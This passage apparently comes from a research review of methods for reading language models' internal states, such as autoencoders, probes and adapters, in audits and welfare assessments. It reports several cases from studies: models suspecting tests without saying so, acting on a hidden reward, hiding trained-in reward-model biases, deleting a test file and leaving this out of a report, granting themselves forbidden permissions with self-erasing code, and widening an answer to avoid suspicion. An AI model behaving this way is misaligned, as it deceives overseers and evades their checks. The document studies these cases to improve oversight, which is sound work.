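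Kutsyk and Zieliński tested both methods on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one control without. They asked 100 general questions five times each and counted a question as a hit if at least one of its five answers described what the model had learned. The average hit rate was 0.66 for SAR and 0.39 for Introspection Adapters. This measure is generous, because a method whose answers were each independently right one time in five would score 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

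The older method was erratic. It scored 1.00 on a model that inserts French phrases into its answers but 0.00 on the one that switches to French. Of the method's answers, 59% confidently described behaviours that the model didn't have, compared with 29% for SAR. An auditor who knew nothing about the model could not easily tell these answers from the correct ones.

SAR has an advantage because it has access to the fine-tuning data, and a person with the same data might simply infer the behaviour from it. Kutsyk and Zieliński offer two pieces of evidence that SAR does more than repeat the data. First, one model was trained only on false answers to trivia questions, which made it give false answers more widely, and its reports included "I tend to say things that are not true". A language model acting as judge counted 420 of 500 such reports as going beyond the training examples, though independent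 raters accepted only about 30% of the reports it had counted. Second, they followed the French-switching model through its fine-tuning. SAR's hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model had barely learned the behaviour, and above 0.50 once the model had mostly learned it. If SAR only repeated the data, it should have done equally well throughout.

This shows that the reports depend on what the model has learned, but a probe's score would too. The researchers extract SAR's direction from the activations just as they would for a probe, and the adapter keeps the model near that direction while it generates text. When Kutsyk and Zieliński substituted a random direction, the reports disappeared. On this reading, the model puts into words a vector that someone else has selected. Attaching the finished adapter to the model as it was before fine-tuning would test this directly. If that earlier model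 still describes the hidden behaviour, the content of the report is in the adapter.

Ferrara acknowledges that his adapters, too, may create a way of reporting instead of revealing one that the model already had. This objection is weaker when the researcher adds less to the model. It barely applies to the single fixed vector that Macar and colleagues used to improve detection, because that vector carried no information about individual trials. An adapter trained on labelled states has millions of adjustable weights and could learn from scratch which name goes with each vector. It would then be a probe that answers in sentences, and a developer should test it as one, on states that were not in its training data. Ferrara's adapter for Qwen would have failed that test on sadness.

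## Audits of models before and after release

An auditor examines a model before or after a company releases it. The model's states arose on their own, so the auditor, unlike Ferrara, has no right answers to check reports against. Outsiders usually can't repeat her measurements because the company keeps the weights private. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish such audits from monitoring a model in use and from investigating incidents afterwards.

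An auditor can check a reading indirectly. If the reading implies a cause, she can look for that cause in the training data. She can also change the input in a way that should change the model's state and see whether the reading changes too, or compare the reading with one from a different method.

### What autoencoders found in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder to study a case where the model switched to Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian before any hint of it in the prompt, such as the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts with five different languages, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model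 later used and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. These examples are good evidence because they don't depend on the autoencoder, but they explain the switching whether or not the model had formed a view about the user's native language.

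In another case, the user asked for a calculation whose answer is 491 and told the model to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and the early result influenced the answer more than the tool's output did. The graph is evidence that the model calculated the answer early, but not that it noticed the discrepancy.

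The evidence is weaker for the task in which a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 always gave odd numbers without the system prompt and almost always gave even ones with it, but it never mentioned the reward. Steering supported the reading, but the researchers built the steering vector with the autoencoder's own reconstructor, so steering wasn't a fully independent check. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt and with numerical noise, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on Anthropic's public interface.

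### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it will look safer than it is. One of Anthropic's tests examines whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and did not mention suspecting a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

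To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a language model grade the descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if even one description referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 it never mentioned a test. Of 50 transcripts of coding sessions inside Anthropic, two showed awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

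These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description is enough. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and its errors were independent, the share of transcripts it flagged by mistake would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The rule can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the model's suspicion appeared more often in its own text than in the descriptions, because the 50 tokens seldom came from the relevant passage. Even the descriptions of tokens next to that passage contained no mention of a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

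They checked the measure by changing things that should affect the model's suspicion that it is being tested. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise. They also steered the model along a direction for being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards it raised measured awareness and steering away from it lowered measured awareness.

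A verbalizer could pass the rewriting check without reading the model's view, by recovering the text from the activations and inferring that it looks like a test. Li and colleagues found this weakness in other verbalizers. Steering is less vulnerable to this problem, but the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one that the verbalizer reads, so the result shows that the verbalizer detects this direction when someone adds it. A useful control would be to have another model judge from the transcript alone whether it looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer is less able to make inferences from the text because it receives only one activation.

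The grader was also lenient. It counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions) as awareness of being tested, although a model can recognise the style of a question without concluding that it is in a test.

### A model with a known secret

One audit exercise did have a known answer. Researchers had trained the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases in the reward models that score answers during training, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for the cause of the model's odd behaviour. The agent could identify the cause with an autoencoder and no access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders didn't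 reliably help.

The autoencoder's success depended on which layer it read. The output of one that read just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, but the output of one that read two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the target, so its weights contained the Oxford documents, and it may have been recalling them rather than reading them from the activations. This is a problem for an auditor who wants to know what was active in a particular call, though hardly for one looking for a hidden motive.

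### Test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes similar readings but takes them at the colon just before each of the model's responses. In simulated conversations meant to provoke misbehaviour, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of a test, mostly without the model mentioning it, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary coding sessions, about 0.3% of turns showed such awareness. These percentages aren't comparable with those for Opus 4.6, which are based on whole transcripts, with readings at 50 positions in each.

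Anthropic also trained a probe on pairs of prompts, one describing a situation as a test and the other not. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer. The company treats agreement between the two as stronger evidence and gives four examples, including one where the model refuses to help buy enriched uranium. But if two unrelated methods each flag 5% of turns, both will flag the same turn 0.25% of the time by chance, and a large audit will contain many such turns.

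Steering gives some evidence that the model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed directions for test awareness in an earlier version of the model, the model mentioned tests less often and misaligned behaviour increased moderately, especially cooperation with misuse. Deception and self-preservation changed little. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, or the directions may also represent a more general wariness.

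In one training episode, the model had instructions to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test and didn't mention the deletion in its report. The verbalizer described concern about grading at roughly 10% of the tokens. Sparse-autoencoder features indicated rule-breaking, but none indicated awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here because the theme recurred often, and suspects that its sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. However, the system prompt had mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the verbalizer could have picked up the theme from it.

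### Probes and self-ratings in welfare assessments

The same system card assesses the model's welfare, in case its states matter morally. Anthropic used the model's own ratings and emotion vectors built from stories, but took the two measurements in different calls.

For the emotion readings, Anthropic generated 450 questions such as "How do you feel about this conversation ending?", took a reading at the token just before the response, and subtracted the average reading for plain factual questions. On a subset of 90 questions, the sadness score was 0.014, and fell to 0.007 when Anthropic rephrased the questions positively. Messages from mildly distressed users scored 0.043. In most other Claude models, questions about the model's situation and messages from distressed users gave similar readings.

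Martorell and Bianchi found that a reading at this token partly predicts the coming answer and shifts with the question. Subtracting the readings for factual questions removes only the part of the shift that all questions share. Anthropic cautions that such vectors aren't specific to the assistant or to lasting moods, and it doesn't treat the readings as evidence for or against subjective experience.

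For the self-ratings, Claude Opus 4.6 interviewed the model about 50 times on each of 17 aspects of its situation. At the end of each interview, the model rated its feelings on a seven-point scale. It chose "mildly negative" in 43.2% of cases, neutral in 20.9% and "mildly positive" in 33.8%. A language model judged its positions on each topic to be highly consistent across interviews, and leading questions influenced it less than they did most earlier models.

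Even consistent answers may only repeat what a model was trained to say. In 83% of the interviews, Mythos Preview's answers raised the concern that its reports were unreliable because they came from training. The commentary *opus 4 7 part 3 model welfare* argues that a later model, Opus 4.7, answers welfare questions as if it had been trained to. It also warns that a company that relies on self-reports and emotion readings may end up optimising those measures instead of welfare.

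To test whether the model's words match its internal states, Anthropic compared the probe readings with a language model judge's ratings of the emotion expressed in the model's answers. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. These correlations relate the probes to the tone of the text, not to the numbers the model gave in interviews. Vectors that predict an answer's tone should correlate with that tone anyway. In one answer, the model described something like resistance but "not distress exactly". The judge rated the emotion 1.2 out of 10, but the depression reading was two standard deviations above average. The high reading could reflect an unexpressed state or a reaction to the word "distress".

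The most informative consistency test measured preferences among 3,600 tasks. When Anthropic reworded the question, for example to ask which task seemed most enjoyable, the new rankings correlated with the original one at 0.73 to 0.89. The correlation was only 0.48 when it asked which task seemed most helpful, so the preferences were not just judgements of helpfulness. In readings taken just before the response, four Claude models had higher arousal on the tasks they preferred (correlations of 0.35 to 0.43), while the correlations for valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. These figures support a link with arousal much better than the link with valence that Anthropic cites as one reason to trust self-reports slightly more.

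According to *fable and mythos model welfare*, the assessment of Claude Mythos 5 follows similar procedures. Self-ratings can still depend on what the model has just read. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi (2026) notes that Opus 5 lowered its estimate of the chance that its interests matter morally to 15–35% after Anthropic gave it a draft of the system card and internal documents. He calls this "stacking the deck".

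### Emotions or situations

Anthropic found that a signal for desperation rose in Mythos Preview as it kept failing a task, then dropped when the model cheated on the test. If this is a functional emotion, a state that works like desperation and drives behaviour, developers could watch for it and try to train calmer models. Peiris suggests that the model instead represents situations, such as an agent running out of options. On this view, the emotion vectors respond because people describe such situations in emotional language, and a monitor based on them would miss dangerous situations that people describe without it.

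Some of the evidence for this comes from steering experiments on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made an earlier version of Mythos Preview deliberate less and act more destructively. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, but so did steering towards "perfectionist" and "analytical", which are character traits rather than emotions. Peiris thinks all of these put the model in a careful, risk-aware context. The emotional account also does not easily explain why negative emotions reduce destructive actions but precede cheating, although different emotions could well have different effects.

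Peiris also cites a case where the model was faced with an unprovable claim. The signal for "desperation" fell when the model settled on a trivial trick, and those for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds this odd for an emotion, since the model had achieved nothing. But people are also pleased with wrong proofs when they believe them, so this case doesn't favour either account.

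The test Peiris proposes would combine methods that Anthropic has reported separately. Anthropic studied two cover-ups with sparse-autoencoder features and a verbalizer, but reported no emotion readings for them. In one, an early version of the model gave itself forbidden permissions with code that then erased itself. In the other, it came across an answer it had been told not to look up, and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. The test would run the emotion probes on both cases. If the readings stay flat while concealment features are active, what matters for safety lies outside the emotion vectors. The test would also run sparse autoencoders on the failed tasks, to see whether cheating features appear before the desperation signal or at the same time.

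If emotion readings stayed flat while a model concealed something, that would show that these probes miss concealment, which is what a developer needs to know. It wouldn't show what the desperation vector represents when a model fails a task, because an agent with emotions could also cover something up calmly. The order in which the two signals appear wouldn't show this either, since the first need not cause the second. Changing one signal while holding the other fixed would be a more direct test.

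### Reasoning without visible steps

Internal readings become more valuable as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In particular, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The institute estimates that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only problems of about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*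 (2026), OpenAI links this ability to better base models and expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve.

Autoencoders require too much compute to fill this gap alone, because describing every token is impractical in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Linear probes require much less. After release, a developer could use probes to pick out suspicious calls and a verbalizer to examine them more closely.

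### What outsiders would need

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and autoencoders for several open models, so others can test the method but can't repeat the findings about Claude. A company could let outsiders judge much more without releasing its weights:

| What the company would publish | What outsiders could judge |
|---|---|
| Model version, full context, layer and readout position | Whether two readings are comparable |
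| Scores for every call, including repeats, rewordings and longer conversations | Whether a reading is consistent, and how much of its variation is noise |
| A self-rating and a reading from before the rating question, both from the same call | Whether the model can report the state |
| Ratings by another model that sees only the text | Whether the activations add information |
| How many transcripts and methods the auditors tried | Whether the published examples could agree by chance |
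| Whether training used the probes or the welfare questions | Whether the measures are still independent of training |

The model version matters because Anthropic ran many of its internal analyses on early versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic does partly address the last row, stating that it never used the features it monitored during training as a direct training signal. For reportability, the most important addition would be self-ratings and readings from the same calls. Anthropic already collects both kinds of data, so it could take a reading at the end of each interview, just before asking for the rating, and publish the pairs.
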